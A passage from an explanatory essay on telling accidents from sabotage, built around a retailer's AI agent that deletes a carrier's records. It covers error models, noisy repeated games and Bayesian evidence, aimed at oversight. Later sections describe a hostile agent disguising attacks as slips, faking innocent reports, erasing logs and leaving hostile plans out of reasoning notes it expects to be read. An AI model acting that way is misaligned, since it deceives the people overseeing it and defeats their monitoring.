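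A slightly wrong model can still lead to large errors about values. Skalse and Abate prove this for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward function, which includes Boltzmann choice. But they note that their proof shows such errors only when the agent has almost no preference between its options. If an agent deletes a file 49.9% of the time and the observer's model is off by 0.2 percentage points, the observer can mistake a slight wish to keep the file for a slight wish to delete it.

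Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, construct a different bad case. By slightly changing the agent's behaviour at exactly the acts that the observer recorded, they can make the error in the inferred reward very large. They consider this unlikely in practice, and prove a more encouraging result for agents whose behaviour responds smoothly to their values:

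$$\text{expected squared error in the reward} \le \frac{2}{c}\times D$$

D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model predicts the agent's behaviour, and c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the assumed values move away from the best-fitting ones. In simulated mazes, a lunar-landing game and data from real people, small errors in the model led to only small errors in the reward.

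This guarantee doesn't cover the constant-rate agent. It requires c to be above zero for both the observer's model and the agent's real behaviour, but the constant-rate agent's c is zero because it behaves the same way whether its loss is 2 or 98. The divergence also depends on the stakes. For an agent that slips 1% of the time, it is 0.04 at a loss of 10 and 0.92 at a loss of 98. A model that is nearly right about everyday errors can therefore be badly wrong about rare, severe ones.

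With little data, it is safer to assume that an agent is less precise than it is. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this in small grid mazes with agents ranging from random to nearly perfect. Slightly underestimating the precision did less damage than overestimating it, and with few observations an underestimate gave the best results. An observer that overestimates precision treats the agent's mistakes as stronger evidence about its goals than they are.

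### Known and assumed biases

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested how much an observer loses by treating every irrational agent as a Boltzmann agent. They simulated agents with known biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or overestimating the chance of good outcomes, and inferred the agents' reward functions using either the correct model of the bias or Boltzmann choice. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice could leave the observer worse off than ignoring the behaviour and keeping its prior. In many cases, an observer that knew the type of bias did better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice, even if it was wrong about how strong the bias was.

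When the observer knew an agent's bias, irrational agents often revealed more about their values than rational ones did. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver that planned three steps ahead gave the observer about half the information needed to identify the right one, while a driver that planned seven steps ahead gave almost none. The three-step driver went off the road to overtake if its reward function put enough weight on speed, but the seven-step driver merged between two cars under all four reward functions.

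An observer can learn about an agent's values from its errors only if the error rate varies with those values. A perfect agent leaves the archive alone whether it would lose 3 or 98, but a Boltzmann agent errs more often when the loss is 3, and an observer can use that difference to tell the two losses apart. If an agent errs at a constant rate, its errors give no information about the size of the loss. An observer with the correct model would know this, but one who assumed a Boltzmann agent would wrongly infer a loss of 4.6.

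More recent work avoids choosing an error model by hand. In *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues trained a neural network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. They tested it in grid mazes on agents with six kinds of behaviour, each with and without added Boltzmann noise. The network recovered close to the maximum reward in every case, and did at least as well as an earlier method that first learns a model of the agent's planning. It also inferred a robot arm's goals well from examples in which the arm moved at random 87% of the time.

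These results ease Chan and colleagues' worry about choosing the wrong model, but only if the observer can train the network on behaviour from the same mix of agents that it will be used to interpret. The carrier would need records from many agents whose values it already knew, including saboteurs that disguise their attacks as slips.

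## How does the error model change cooperation over repeated encounters?

A carrier that shares a data store with a retailer's agent for years can learn from more than one deletion. But it also has to respond to each one, and the agent then has to judge the response. If the carrier locks the agent out after an honest mistake, the agent may take the lockout for hostility and retaliate.

Researchers mostly study this problem in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with noise, in which a player occasionally does the opposite of what it chose. In a common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

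Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose both companies' agents use it and the retailer's agent defects by mistake. In the next round, the carrier's agent copies that defection while the retailer's agent copies the carrier's earlier cooperation. They keep taking turns defecting until another mistake, which may restore cooperation or leave both defecting. In the long run, each player cooperates only half the time, however rare mistakes are, because the mistakes that restore cooperation are as rare as those that disrupt it. According to *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022), only three of the deterministic strategies based on the previous round alone cooperate fully with themselves as mistakes become rare.

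### Waiting to see whether a defection is repeated

*Accident or Intention* (Au and Nau, 2006) describes a program that delays classifying a defection as accidental or intentional. It introduces the idea with a British officer's story from the trenches. After a salvo landed near the British during a quiet spell, a German soldier climbed onto his parapet, apologised and blamed the Prussian artillery. The British could believe him because his unit had kept the peace until then.

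The program learns rules about the other player, such as "it cooperates after we have both cooperated", from what that player does several times in a row in the same situation. If the player later breaks a rule, the program keeps the rule and counts the violations. One act that fits the rule resets the count to zero. The program treats the player as having changed only if the count exceeds a threshold, which was 4 in the best version.

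A threshold of 1 would be too low, because slips can come in clusters. In the 2005 competition that Au and Nau entered, the slip rate was 10% and each game lasted 200 rounds. A game had an 84% chance of including slips in two successive rounds and a 16% chance of including three in a row. Their best program came third out of 165, behind two entries that each had a team of helper programs feeding it points, while tit-for-tat came 33rd. Against programs outside such teams, their program and its opponent both cooperated in 54% of rounds, compared with 33% for tit-for-tat.

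Au and Nau acknowledge that a "hypocrite" could exploit this tolerance by playing tit-for-tat most of the time and occasionally defecting for no reason. The program would treat these defections as noise, so it has the same weakness as the carrier that excuses a patient saboteur. It also doesn't account for how much harm each defection does.

### When players can see what the other meant

Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, tested how much of the damage from slips comes from not knowing the other player's intentions. They showed some people both what their partner had chosen and what had actually happened. The experimenters reversed one choice in eight at random and told participants beforehand. After each round, there was a 7/8 chance that the game continued with the same partner. A player who cooperated always gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3 points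 in some sessions and 8 in others. The table shows how often people chose to cooperate in their last four games.

| Benefit to the partner | Errors, intentions shown | No errors | Errors, intentions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 60% | 49% | 32% |
| 8 points | 75% | 78% | 59% |

Showing people their partners' intentions restored cooperation to about the level without errors, or slightly above it when the benefit was small. When a partner's action differed from their intention, people's next choice matched the intention 82% of the time. Most of the lost cooperation therefore came from uncertainty about what the partner had meant, although people still lost points because of the errors.

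In a study by Rand and colleagues, participants who could not see each other's intentions were more lenient when a defection did more harm. Strategies that overlook at least a first defection made up an estimated 63% or so when a defection deprived the partner of 8 points, but about 18% when it deprived them of 3. An observer who treats severity as evidence of intent would be less lenient when the harm was greater. But these participants knew that each choice had a one-in-eight chance of going wrong whatever the stakes, so the size of the harm was not evidence of intent. They also had more to gain from staying on good terms when cooperation was worth 8 points. The carrier should likewise judge separately how likely it is that the deletion was an accident and how much it would lose by ending the relationship if it was.

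A minority responded to accidents even when they could see their partner's intention. With the smaller benefit, about 15% of people used a strategy that counted accidental defections against a partner. With the larger benefit, about 19% forgave partners who had tried to defect but cooperated by mistake.

### Inferring what the other meant

The carrier has to infer its neighbour's intentions, as does the reciprocator in the simulations by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, which cares about partners it believes to be reciprocators too. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator. After each act, it updates its belief about the partner's type using the likelihood

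$$P(a \mid \text{type}) = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon & \text{if } a \text{ is that type's best act} \\ \varepsilon/|G| & \text{for every other act} \end{cases}$$

where |G| is the number of acts available. (The probabilities add up to slightly less than 1; dividing by |G| − 1 would correct this.)

A refusal to help therefore lowers the agent's trust but may not end it. An agent that has seen a lot of cooperation from its partner will dismiss a single refusal as a slip, while an agent that has just met its partner will take the same refusal more seriously. Tit-for-tat and its variants can't make this distinction. Even the generous version, which forgives a fixed share of defections, forgives long-standing partners and new ones at the same rate.

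Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated populations in which agents copied the types that earned the most. When each pair played nine games, reciprocators outcompeted selfish agents at error rates up to about 30%. In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation among the older strategies broke down once the error rate passed 10%.

Misperceptions did more damage than slips. When agents met only once and judged each other by watching, cooperation could survive slip rates above 20% if enough encounters were public. But even when every encounter was public, selfish agents took over once observers misread 7.5% of acts. After a slip, everyone sees the same wrong act, but after a misperception, two observers hold different beliefs without knowing it. Two companies that keep separate, slightly faulty logs would have this problem.

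### When both sides infer

Inference can also destroy cooperation if both players rely on it. In the simulations by Mahadew and Shock described earlier, agents that played copies of themselves forgave a single defection at slip rates of 5% and 10% but not at 15%. The table shows how cooperation changed. The third column gives the probability that the partner means to cooperate for five rounds in a row, which is how far ahead these agents plan. The last column gives the most cooperation possible at that slip rate if both agents always meant to cooperate.

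| Slip rate | Partner means to cooperate next round | For five rounds | Observed mutual cooperation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.954 | 0.79 | 80% | 90% |
| 10% | 0.907 | 0.61 | 60% | 81% |
| 15% | 0.761 | 0.26 | 25% | 72% |

Between slip rates of 10% and 15%, cooperation fell by more than half, although the extra slips alone would have reduced it only from 81% to 72%. The rest came from retaliation. Suppose the slip rate is 5% and an agent has wrongly punished a partner that meant to cooperate. It has learned that after such a round, the partner means to cooperate with probability only 0.45. If the partner now defects, the probability that this was a slip is

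$$\frac{0.45 \times 0.05}{0.45 \times 0.05 + 0.55 \times 0.95} \approx 0.04$$

The agent concludes that the partner meant to defect, and it is probably right, because the partner is retaliating. Both agents then use each retaliation to predict what the other will do. Even if all their inferences after the first mistake are accurate, those inferences can keep the retaliation going.

The five-round probabilities closely match the observed cooperation, but Mahadew and Shock caution that three noise levels are too few to show that one determines the other. Cooperation did not collapse against tit-for-tat, which follows a fixed rule, and this is better evidence that mutual inference causes the collapse.

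How often agents update their model of the partner also affects cooperation. In shorter trial runs at a 5% slip rate, agents that updated every 50 rounds achieved mutual cooperation 82% of the time, compared with 16% for agents that updated every five rounds. Against tit-for-tat, the agents that updated more often did slightly better. If the retailer's agent also learns from the carrier's behaviour, the carrier has good reason to revise its opinion of that agent slowly.

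### What would change if costly slips were rarer?

All four studies assume a constant error rate, as does most work on this game. In three of them the payoffs are also the same in every round, so it would be hard to notice if errors depended on the stakes. The Bayesian Reciprocator, however, plays games in which an agent can give up c so that its partner gains c + b, where b varies from game to game. A selfish agent gains c by withholding help, while a reciprocator that fully trusts its partner loses b because it values both agents' payoffs equally.

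Suppose an observer thinks there is a 90% chance that its partner is such a reciprocator and a 10% chance that it is selfish. Helping would lower the partner's payoff by 1, and the partner does not help. The next table shows the observer's updated probability that the partner is a reciprocator under a constant error rate of 2.5%, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use in their main simulations, and under Boltzmann choice with a precision of 1.

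| Loss to a trusting reciprocator | Constant rate | Boltzmann choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 77% |
| 2 | 19% | 59% |
| 5 | 19% | 8% |
| 10 | 19% | 0.06% |

The stakes-sensitive (Boltzmann) observer is more forgiving than the constant-rate observer when the loss is below about 4, and less forgiving when it is above. Suppose the observer can then give up 1 to give the partner 6. A reciprocator does this if its belief in the partner exceeds one in six, or 17%. The constant-rate observer therefore keeps helping however much the partner withheld, while the Boltzmann observer stops helping only if the partner withheld a lot.

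The partner's loss also depends on how much it trusts the observer. If the partner believes with probability B that the observer is a reciprocator, it loses B(c + b) − c by withholding help. With c at 1 and b at 5, the loss is 5 at full trust but only 2 when B is one half, the starting belief in the simulations. Under Boltzmann choice, this smaller loss raises the error rate from 0.7% to 12%. At a first meeting, when both are only half sure of each other, a stakes-sensitive observer that sees a refusal still gives the partner a 14% chance of being a reciprocator, while a constant-rate observer gives it 2.5%. After the same refusal in an established relationship, the stakes-sensitive observer gives the partner an 8% chance and the constant-rate observer gives it 19%. Making errors depend on value therefore makes an observer more patient with strangers and less patient with old partners, as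 well as harsher about large harms.

Boltzmann errors could also make feuds harder to end. A retaliation lowers the partner's trust, so the partner has less to lose from its next error and is more likely to make one. But errors between agents that trust each other would be so rare that few feuds would start. Someone would have to rerun the simulations with Boltzmann errors to find out which effect is larger.

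### Which convention survives rare mistakes?

In a large population, errors can matter even if no agent tries to interpret them. Suppose ten companies' agents share the store, and each night every agent either leaves its files open for the others to use or locks them. In each pair, the agents get 8 each if both leave their files open and 6 each if both lock them. If only one locks, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. The payoffs come from an example by Bergin and Lipman, with the files added here. Once all the agents make the same choice, none gains by switching alone, so either convention could last forever if nobody made mistakes.

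*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) showed that rare mistakes determine which of the two conventions prevails in the long run. Suppose each of ten agents does whatever would have been best against the others' choices the night before, except that with a small probability it does the opposite. It takes four simultaneous mistakes to move the population from open files to locking, but seven to move it back. If every agent errs on 1% of nights, four mistakes coincide about one night in 500,000, and seven about one night in 860 billion. The population therefore spends almost all its time locking, although everyone would be better off with open files. Locking is the risk-dominant convention, meaning the better choice for an agent that thinks the others are equally likely to do either.

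Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, reached a similar conclusion for agents that see only some of others' recent actions. When mistakes are very rare, a population typically follows one convention nearly all the time, and Young gave a general method for finding that convention.

These predictions are for the very long run. At an error rate of 1%, ten agents that started with open files would keep them open for about 1,400 years on average. At 10%, they would switch to locked files within about 80 nights. The calculation also assumes that agents err independently. If they all run on the same language model, one faulty update could easily make four of them lock their files on the same night.

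Bergin and Lipman objected that the result depends on using the same error rate under both conventions. If mistakes are really experiments, agents that already earn the highest possible payoff have little reason to try anything else. If the ten agents err on 1% of nights when everyone locks but on only 0.01% when everyone leaves files open, the open-files convention lasts about 55 times as long as the locking convention, which reverses the prediction.

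Bergin and Lipman proved a much more general version of this. For any long-run pattern that is possible without mistakes, including any division of time between the two conventions, some set of error rates that shrink to zero will produce it. To get every pattern, some rates have to shrink faster than others, because if the ratio between them is fixed, the original prediction returns once mistakes are rare enough. In the example, if agents always err a hundredth as often with open files as with locked ones, the model predicts locking again once the error rate with locked files falls below about 0.3%. They conclude that a prediction based on rare mistakes needs an explanation of why the mistakes happen.

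van Damme and Weibull responded with the model described earlier, in which agents pay to reduce their errors and so make costly errors less often. In the file-sharing example, an agent loses 4 by locking when everyone else leaves files open (it gets 4 instead of 8), and 6 by leaving files open when everyone else locks. Mistakes are therefore rarer under locking, which was already harder to disrupt. The same is true of every symmetric game with two choices and two such conventions, because the risk-dominant convention is always the one that costs more to leave by mistake. Agents that experiment less when they earn more would protect open files, but agents that take more care when they have more to lose protect locking.

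### When the steepness of the decline matters

Games in which the two sides have different payoffs are harder to analyze. van Damme and Weibull show that Young's predictions still hold if all error rates shrink at comparable speeds as taking care becomes easier. A logarithmic control cost meets this condition because it keeps the ratio between two error rates roughly fixed. Boltzmann choice doesn't meet it, because as precision increases, the rate of the error that loses more payoff falls toward zero relative to the rate of the other.

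One of their games illustrates the danger. Suppose retailers' agents and carriers' agents must use the same file format. Format A is worth 5 to a retailer and 1 to a carrier, format B is worth 2 to each, and a mismatch is worth nothing. In Young's model, each agent responds to a sample of recent choices by the other side. If everyone uses A, the population will switch to B when a third of the retailers' choices in a sample are mistakes, or five-sevenths of the carriers'. If everyone uses B, it will switch to A when two-sevenths of the carriers' choices are mistakes, or two-thirds of the retailers'.

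With a constant error rate, only these shares matter, so A is slightly harder to disrupt. But a carrier loses only 1 by mistakenly abandoning A, while every other mistake means a loss of at least 2. If mistakes become rare fast enough as the loss rises, the smaller losses from carriers' mistakes under A can outweigh its advantage in shares. To compare the models when errors are very rare, the table multiplies the share of mistakes needed by how improbable each mistake is on a logarithmic scale. That improbability is the same for all mistakes under a constant rate, proportional to the loss under Boltzmann choice, and proportional to the square of the loss with normally distributed noise. The scores are for the easiest way out of each convention and are comparable only within a row.

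| Error model | Difficulty of leaving A | Difficulty of leaving B | Convention that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, or logarithmic control cost | 0.33 | 0.29 | A |
| Boltzmann choice | 0.71 | 0.57 | A |
| Normal noise | 0.71 | 1.14 | B |

Boltzmann choice fails the condition but happens to give the same answer here as a constant error rate, while normal noise gives the opposite answer. Van Damme and Weibull also construct a control cost that makes the error rate fall steeply over some ranges of loss and gently over others. The favoured convention can then keep changing as errors become rarer, so there is no definite prediction.

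The choice of format therefore depends on how much less often agents make errors when the stakes are higher. If software agents responded to stakes as weakly as the students who counted coloured balls, format A would be the better choice.

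## How can an observer choose between the models or combine them?

The carrier doesn't have to choose between a constant error rate and one that falls with the stakes. The retailer's agent might follow Boltzmann choice on most nights but occasionally tremble, acting with no regard to value. If it trembles with probability ε and then picks any of n acts at random,

$$P(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{\beta V(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta V(b)}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{n}$$

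With only two acts, a caring agent that would lose L by deleting the carrier's records deletes them with probability

$$e(L) = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1+e^{\beta L}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

Like the false beliefs described earlier, the tremble gives the error rate a minimum, so the probability of an accident has a minimum too. The table shows that probability using the earlier values, which were a prior chance of hostility of 1 in 1,000, a precision of 1 and a gain of 3 for a hostile agent.

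| Chance of deleting the records by a tremble (ε/2) | Loss of 5 | Loss of 10 | Loss of 20 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 4.5% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 88% | 13% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 89% | 52% | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 91% | 91% |

At a loss of 5, rare trembles add little to the error rate, because Boltzmann choice already produces an error 0.7% of the time, but at a loss of 20, nearly all errors are trembles. If trembles delete the records more often than about one night in 1,050, an accident is the more likely explanation no matter how valuable the records are.

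### Evidence from choices between gambles

Economists have compared error models in experiments where people choose between pairs of gambles. Camerer and Harless (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, developed a way to judge theories of such choices that also uses the answers a theory fails to predict. Their method assumes that people are equally likely to make a mistake on every question. Hey and Orme (1994) assumed instead that people misjudge the difference in value between two gambles by a normally distributed amount, so they rarely choose wrongly when the difference is large.

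Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, tested the constant-rate and value-based assumptions on Hey and Orme's data, in which 80 people answered the same 100 questions twice, several days apart. They combined each assumption with nine theories of how people value gambles, then ranked the 18 resulting models for each person. The constant-rate assumption generally did better, but neither suited everyone. For two of the first four people, all nine constant-rate models ranked highest, while for another, eight of the top nine models were value-based. The search program may have missed the best fit for some constant-rate models, which should then have ranked even higher. Because Carbone and Hey fitted each assumption separately, their test can't identify people who both misjudge close choices and occasionally press the wrong button.

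Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002) tested combinations in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, using two groups of 46 people who each faced 90 pairs of gambles. The best-fitting model combined a tremble with preferences that vary from one question to the next, rather than with misjudged values, so the result supports adding a tremble more than it supports Boltzmann choice. If only preferences vary, nobody, except by trembling, picks an option that is worse by every preference they might have. On that account, an agent that always cares at least a little about the carrier and gains nothing from a deletion would delete the archive only by a tremble.

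Economists now use the tremble mostly as an addition to other models, according to Bland, Conte and Moffatt in *Experimental Data and Econometrics*. By itself it is too crude, because it ignores the stakes. But without it, a few wrong button presses on easy questions can look like strong evidence against a theory that is otherwise right. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) adds a tremble to a model of cooperation to allow for such slips and for inattention. *Testing for the presence of a tremble in economic experiments* (Moffatt and Peters, 2001) develops statistical tests for whether a set of choices contains trembles.

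Researchers have also fitted the combination to language models. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B play three games about shared money and resources. They modeled the players by combining Boltzmann choice with a tremble, short-sighted planning and a tendency to repeat the last move. This model predicted new choices better than one in which the players planned perfectly and almost always took their best act. That comparison removed all the imperfections at once, so it doesn't show how much the tremble contributed.

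### When the observer is unsure which model is right

The carrier may not know whether its neighbour trembles at all. Suppose it gives a weight of 95% to Boltzmann choice at precision 1 and 5% to a constant slip rate of 1 in 100. At a loss of 20, the carrier should expect a caring agent to delete the records with probability 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000, to which Boltzmann choice adds only about two in a billion. A hostile agent deletes them with probability 0.954, averaged over the two models. So

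$$P(\text{accident} \mid \text{deletion}) = \frac{0.999 \times 0.0005}{0.999 \times 0.0005 + 0.001 \times 0.954} \approx 0.34$$

An engineer who is 95% sure of Boltzmann choice can therefore be only about 66% sure that the deletion was deliberate.

The deletion is evidence about the models as well as about the agent, so an observer should update the weights on the models before averaging their verdicts. The deletion is about 12 times as probable under the constant rate as under Boltzmann choice, which raises the weight on the constant rate from 5% to 38%. Multiplying 38% by that model's verdict of 91% gives the 34%. Averaging with the original weights would mistakenly give 5% of 91%, or less than 5%.

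When the loss is extreme, nearly all the probability of an accident comes from the model whose error rate falls most slowly, even if the observer gave that model little weight. A weight of 1% on the constant rate makes the probability of an accident 9%, and a weight of 10% makes it 51%. If the carrier instead put its 5% weight on the logarithmic control cost, under which errors fall roughly in inverse proportion to the loss, the probability would be 41% at a loss of 20 and 13% at a loss of 98.

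When judging a single deletion, a carrier that gives 5% weight to a slip rate of 1 in 100 reaches the same conclusion as one that is certain the agent slips once in 2,000 nights. If the deletion turns out to be an accident, the first carrier should become almost certain that the constant rate is right and expect another slip with probability 1 in 100 each night, while the second should still expect one slip in 2,000 nights.

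### Comparing cheap and costly errors

The carrier can find out which model fits by comparing the agent's error rates when little is at stake and when a lot is. The retailer's own files are the best ones to watch, because even an agent indifferent to the carrier has a reason to protect them. If, as before, the agent errs 1% of the time at a loss of 4.6, then at a loss of 10 it would still err 1% of the time under a constant error rate, but only once in 22,000 times under Boltzmann choice.

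If the agent then handles 300 of the files whose deletion would cause a greater loss, and makes no slip, that result has a probability of 5% under the constant rate and 99% under Boltzmann choice. The odds of the constant rate therefore fall by a factor of 20, and its weight falls from 5% to 0.3%. The probability that the carrier's deletion, at a loss of 20, was an accident drops from 34% to less than 3%.

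That calculation compares only two models. The clean record is strong evidence against a constant rate of 1 in 100 but not against a tremble of 1 in 2,000, which would produce 300 clean trials 86% of the time. If the carrier knew that its neighbour trembled that rarely, the probability of an accident would return to 34%.

Psychologists who study perception estimate how often people lapse from the level at which accuracy stops improving as questions get easier. *Psychophysical measurements in children* explains that a person who lapses 5% of the time and then guesses between two answers levels off at 97.5% correct, because half the guesses are right. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts only the errors that remain at this plateau as lapses. Errors on the easiest question in a test aren't necessarily lapses, since the question may still be hard for someone with poor perception.

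The carrier could also mistake Boltzmann errors for a tremble. An agent with a precision of 0.5 errs 0.7% of the time at a loss of 10. At a loss of 20, its Boltzmann errors fall to one in 22,000, while any tremble would continue at the same rate. To tell the two apart, the carrier has to keep raising the stakes until the error rate stops falling, and the agent has to know that the stakes have risen.

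### How many clean trials are enough?

The most informative occasions are those where errors are rarest, so the carrier will often observe none at all. If the true rate is e, the probability of n independent trials without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the data don't rule out at the usual 95% level:

$$e_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The carrier therefore needs 30,000 clean trials, or 82 years at one a night, to establish a bound of 1 in 10,000. If the agent slips once, the carrier needs about 47,000 trials. At high stakes, an accident becomes the likelier explanation if the tremble is at least about 1 in 1,050, and ruling out a tremble that large takes about 3,100 clean trials.

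Real tests are usually far shorter. In *Psychophysics with children*, participants answered 16 very easy questions meant to catch lapses, and most made no errors. A perfect score rules out only error rates above 17%. A single wrong answer implies a lapse rate of 12.5%, again because half of all guesses are right. Abels and colleagues repeated 100 scenarios ten times in each game to help separate imprecise choices from trembles, but even 1,000 trials without an error can't rule out an error rate below 3 in 1,000.

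The bound is also higher than the rate the carrier should use in its verdict. If the carrier considered every rate equally likely before testing, its average estimate after n nights without a mistake would be 1/(n + 2). After 1,000 such nights, the estimate is about 1 in 1,000, and the probability of an accident at a loss of 20 is 51%. The verdict is then almost evenly balanced, unless the carrier had other reasons to expect fewer errors.

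The retailer could run many copies of its agent at once, but repeating one task 30,000 times tests only one situation. If a test store contained no folders that were really pointers to other files, no number of successful runs would reveal the false belief behind the Claude Code deletion.

Testing each stage of an accident separately takes fewer trials than testing the whole accident at once. Suppose the agent can delete the archive by mistake only if it types a wrong path and then fails to notice when it checks. If it types 300 paths correctly, it probably types fewer than 1 in 100 wrong. If the retailer then plants 300 wrong paths and the agent catches them all, it probably misses fewer than 1 in 100. Multiplying these limits gives a limit of 1 in 10,000 for mistaken deletions after 600 trials instead of 30,000, with slightly less confidence. But this works only if the agent catches its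 own mistakes as reliably as planted ones.

### Evidence beyond the deletion

Because data on rare errors are so scarce, the carrier may learn more from what the agent did before and after the deletion. By Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of an accident by the probability of that evidence if the deletion was an accident, divided by its probability if the deletion was an attack.

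The next table starts from the 34% above and again includes only caring and hostile agents. The probabilities of the evidence are invented. The last two columns show how much the result depends on whether a hostile agent pretends to be innocent.

| Evidence | Probability after an accident | After an attack, no pretence | After an attack, with pretence | Chance of an accident, no pretence | Chance of an accident, with pretence |
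|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restores the files promptly | 50% | 5% | 40% | 84% | 40% |
| Reports the deletion unprompted | 20% | 1% | 20% | 91% | 34% |
| Its written reasoning contains no hostile plan | 99% | 30% | 95% | 63% | 35% |
| Agrees to give up delete access | 80% | 10% | 20% | 81% | 68% |

A saboteur gives up little by imitating an honest report, especially if the carrier is sure to notice the loss anyway. Silence is weak evidence of guilt, since most agents whose reactions Zhong and colleagues could trace also carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. With the table's numbers, silence lowers the probability of an accident only from 34% to 30%.

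Prompt repair is harder to fake, because restoring everything undoes the harm that a hostile agent wanted. But a saboteur could restore most of the files and leave out the important ones, or copy the records for later use before putting them back. The carrier should check what was restored before counting the repair in the agent's favor. An indifferent agent may also repair the damage to keep its access, so repair is stronger evidence against hostility than for care.

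Concealment is evidence against an accident. If an agent erases its log entries after 2% of accidents and 40% of attacks, finding them erased lowers the probability of an accident from 34% to 2.5%. An intact log is only weak evidence of an accident, because a careful saboteur would leave the log alone. An accident can also erase the entries, if the faulty command that deleted the records deleted the log too.

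A record of the agent's reasoning could show whether the error was in choosing the act or in carrying it out. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera note that execution skill is easy to measure when an observer can see every intended act, because the error is the gap between what the player aimed at and what happened. If the agent's notes list the retailer's old files as the target and the command deleted the carrier's, the deletion was a slip. If the notes describe the carrier's records as old duplicates, it was a decision error. The notes can also expose hostility, as the private plans of commitment-breaking language models did in the games described earlier. But an agent that expects the carrier to read its notes can leave the plan out or record a mistaken belief it never held. Notes written before the deletion, in storage that the agent can't edit, are better evidence than an explanation written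 afterwards.

The carrier could also ask the agent how much it values others' interests, but the answer may not predict how it acts. Abels and colleagues gave their three models standard questionnaires and allocation tasks without assigning them a persona, and the models weighted their own payoff and the other party's about equally. In the games, the same models gave almost no weight to their partner's payoff.

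Ke's theory of mistakes suggests a request that makes caring harder to fake. An agent that expects to make mistakes values a set of options by its average result, mistakes included, so it is better off without a disastrous option it might choose by accident. An agent whose wishes change would prefer to keep the option in case it wants it later. The carrier could therefore ask the retailer's agent to give up its power to delete the archive. A caring agent that doesn't need this access loses nothing by agreeing, while a hostile agent loses its next opportunity to do harm. Agreement is weaker evidence if the agent can do as much damage some other way, and refusal is weak evidence if its work requires the access.

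These pieces of evidence are not independent, because an agent that fakes one will probably fake others. Suppose the agent restores the files, reports the deletion and has harmless notes. If hostile agents never pretended that their attacks were accidents, an observer could multiply the three ratios and find the combined evidence 660 times as probable after an accident as after an attack. The probability of an accident would then rise from 34% to 99.7%. If one hostile agent in ten pretends, the combined ratio is only 13 and the probability rises to 87%. Further evidence that a pretender can easily supply will hardly raise that probability.

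### When should the carrier act on its verdict?

The carrier still has to decide what to do. Let p be the probability that the deletion was an accident. Let B be the cost of blaming wrongly, which means locking out a well-meaning agent, and X the cost of excusing wrongly, which means leaving a saboteur with access. Both are costs compared with the right decision. Locking the agent out has an expected cost of pB and excusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)X, so the carrier should lock it out if

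$$p < \frac{X}{B+X}$$

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the carrier should lock the agent out when the probability that it is blameless is below 50%. If wrongly blaming the agent does 100 units of harm, because it disrupts deliveries and may start a round of retaliation, and wrongly excusing it does 60, the threshold is 37.5%. A probability of 34% is slightly below that, so the carrier should lock the agent out.

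Severity can affect this decision even if it doesn't affect the judgment about whether the deletion was an accident. With a constant slip rate of 1 in 100, the odds of an accident are about 10 to 1 whatever the records were worth. The carrier should still lock the agent out if leaving a saboteur in place would do more than ten times as much harm as locking out an honest agent. If a future attack could ruin the company, the engineer and the colleague could agree on what to do even if they disagree about whether the deletion was an accident.

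A well-meaning agent that makes more mistakes can also do more damage. If it really deletes the archive by mistake on 1% of nights, locking it out would prevent those deletions too, which lowers B, the net loss from locking out a well-meaning agent. Frequent mistakes are therefore a reason to restrict what an agent can delete, as well as a reason to excuse it.

The carrier could instead make its records read-only for the retailer's agent while it investigates. Suppose this prevents any further deletion and costs 15 whether the agent is honest or hostile. With B at 100 and X at 60, this response has the lowest expected cost whenever the probability of an accident is between 15% and 75%. At 34%, the expected cost is 34 for locking the agent out and 39 for excusing it, both more than twice the cost of read-only access.
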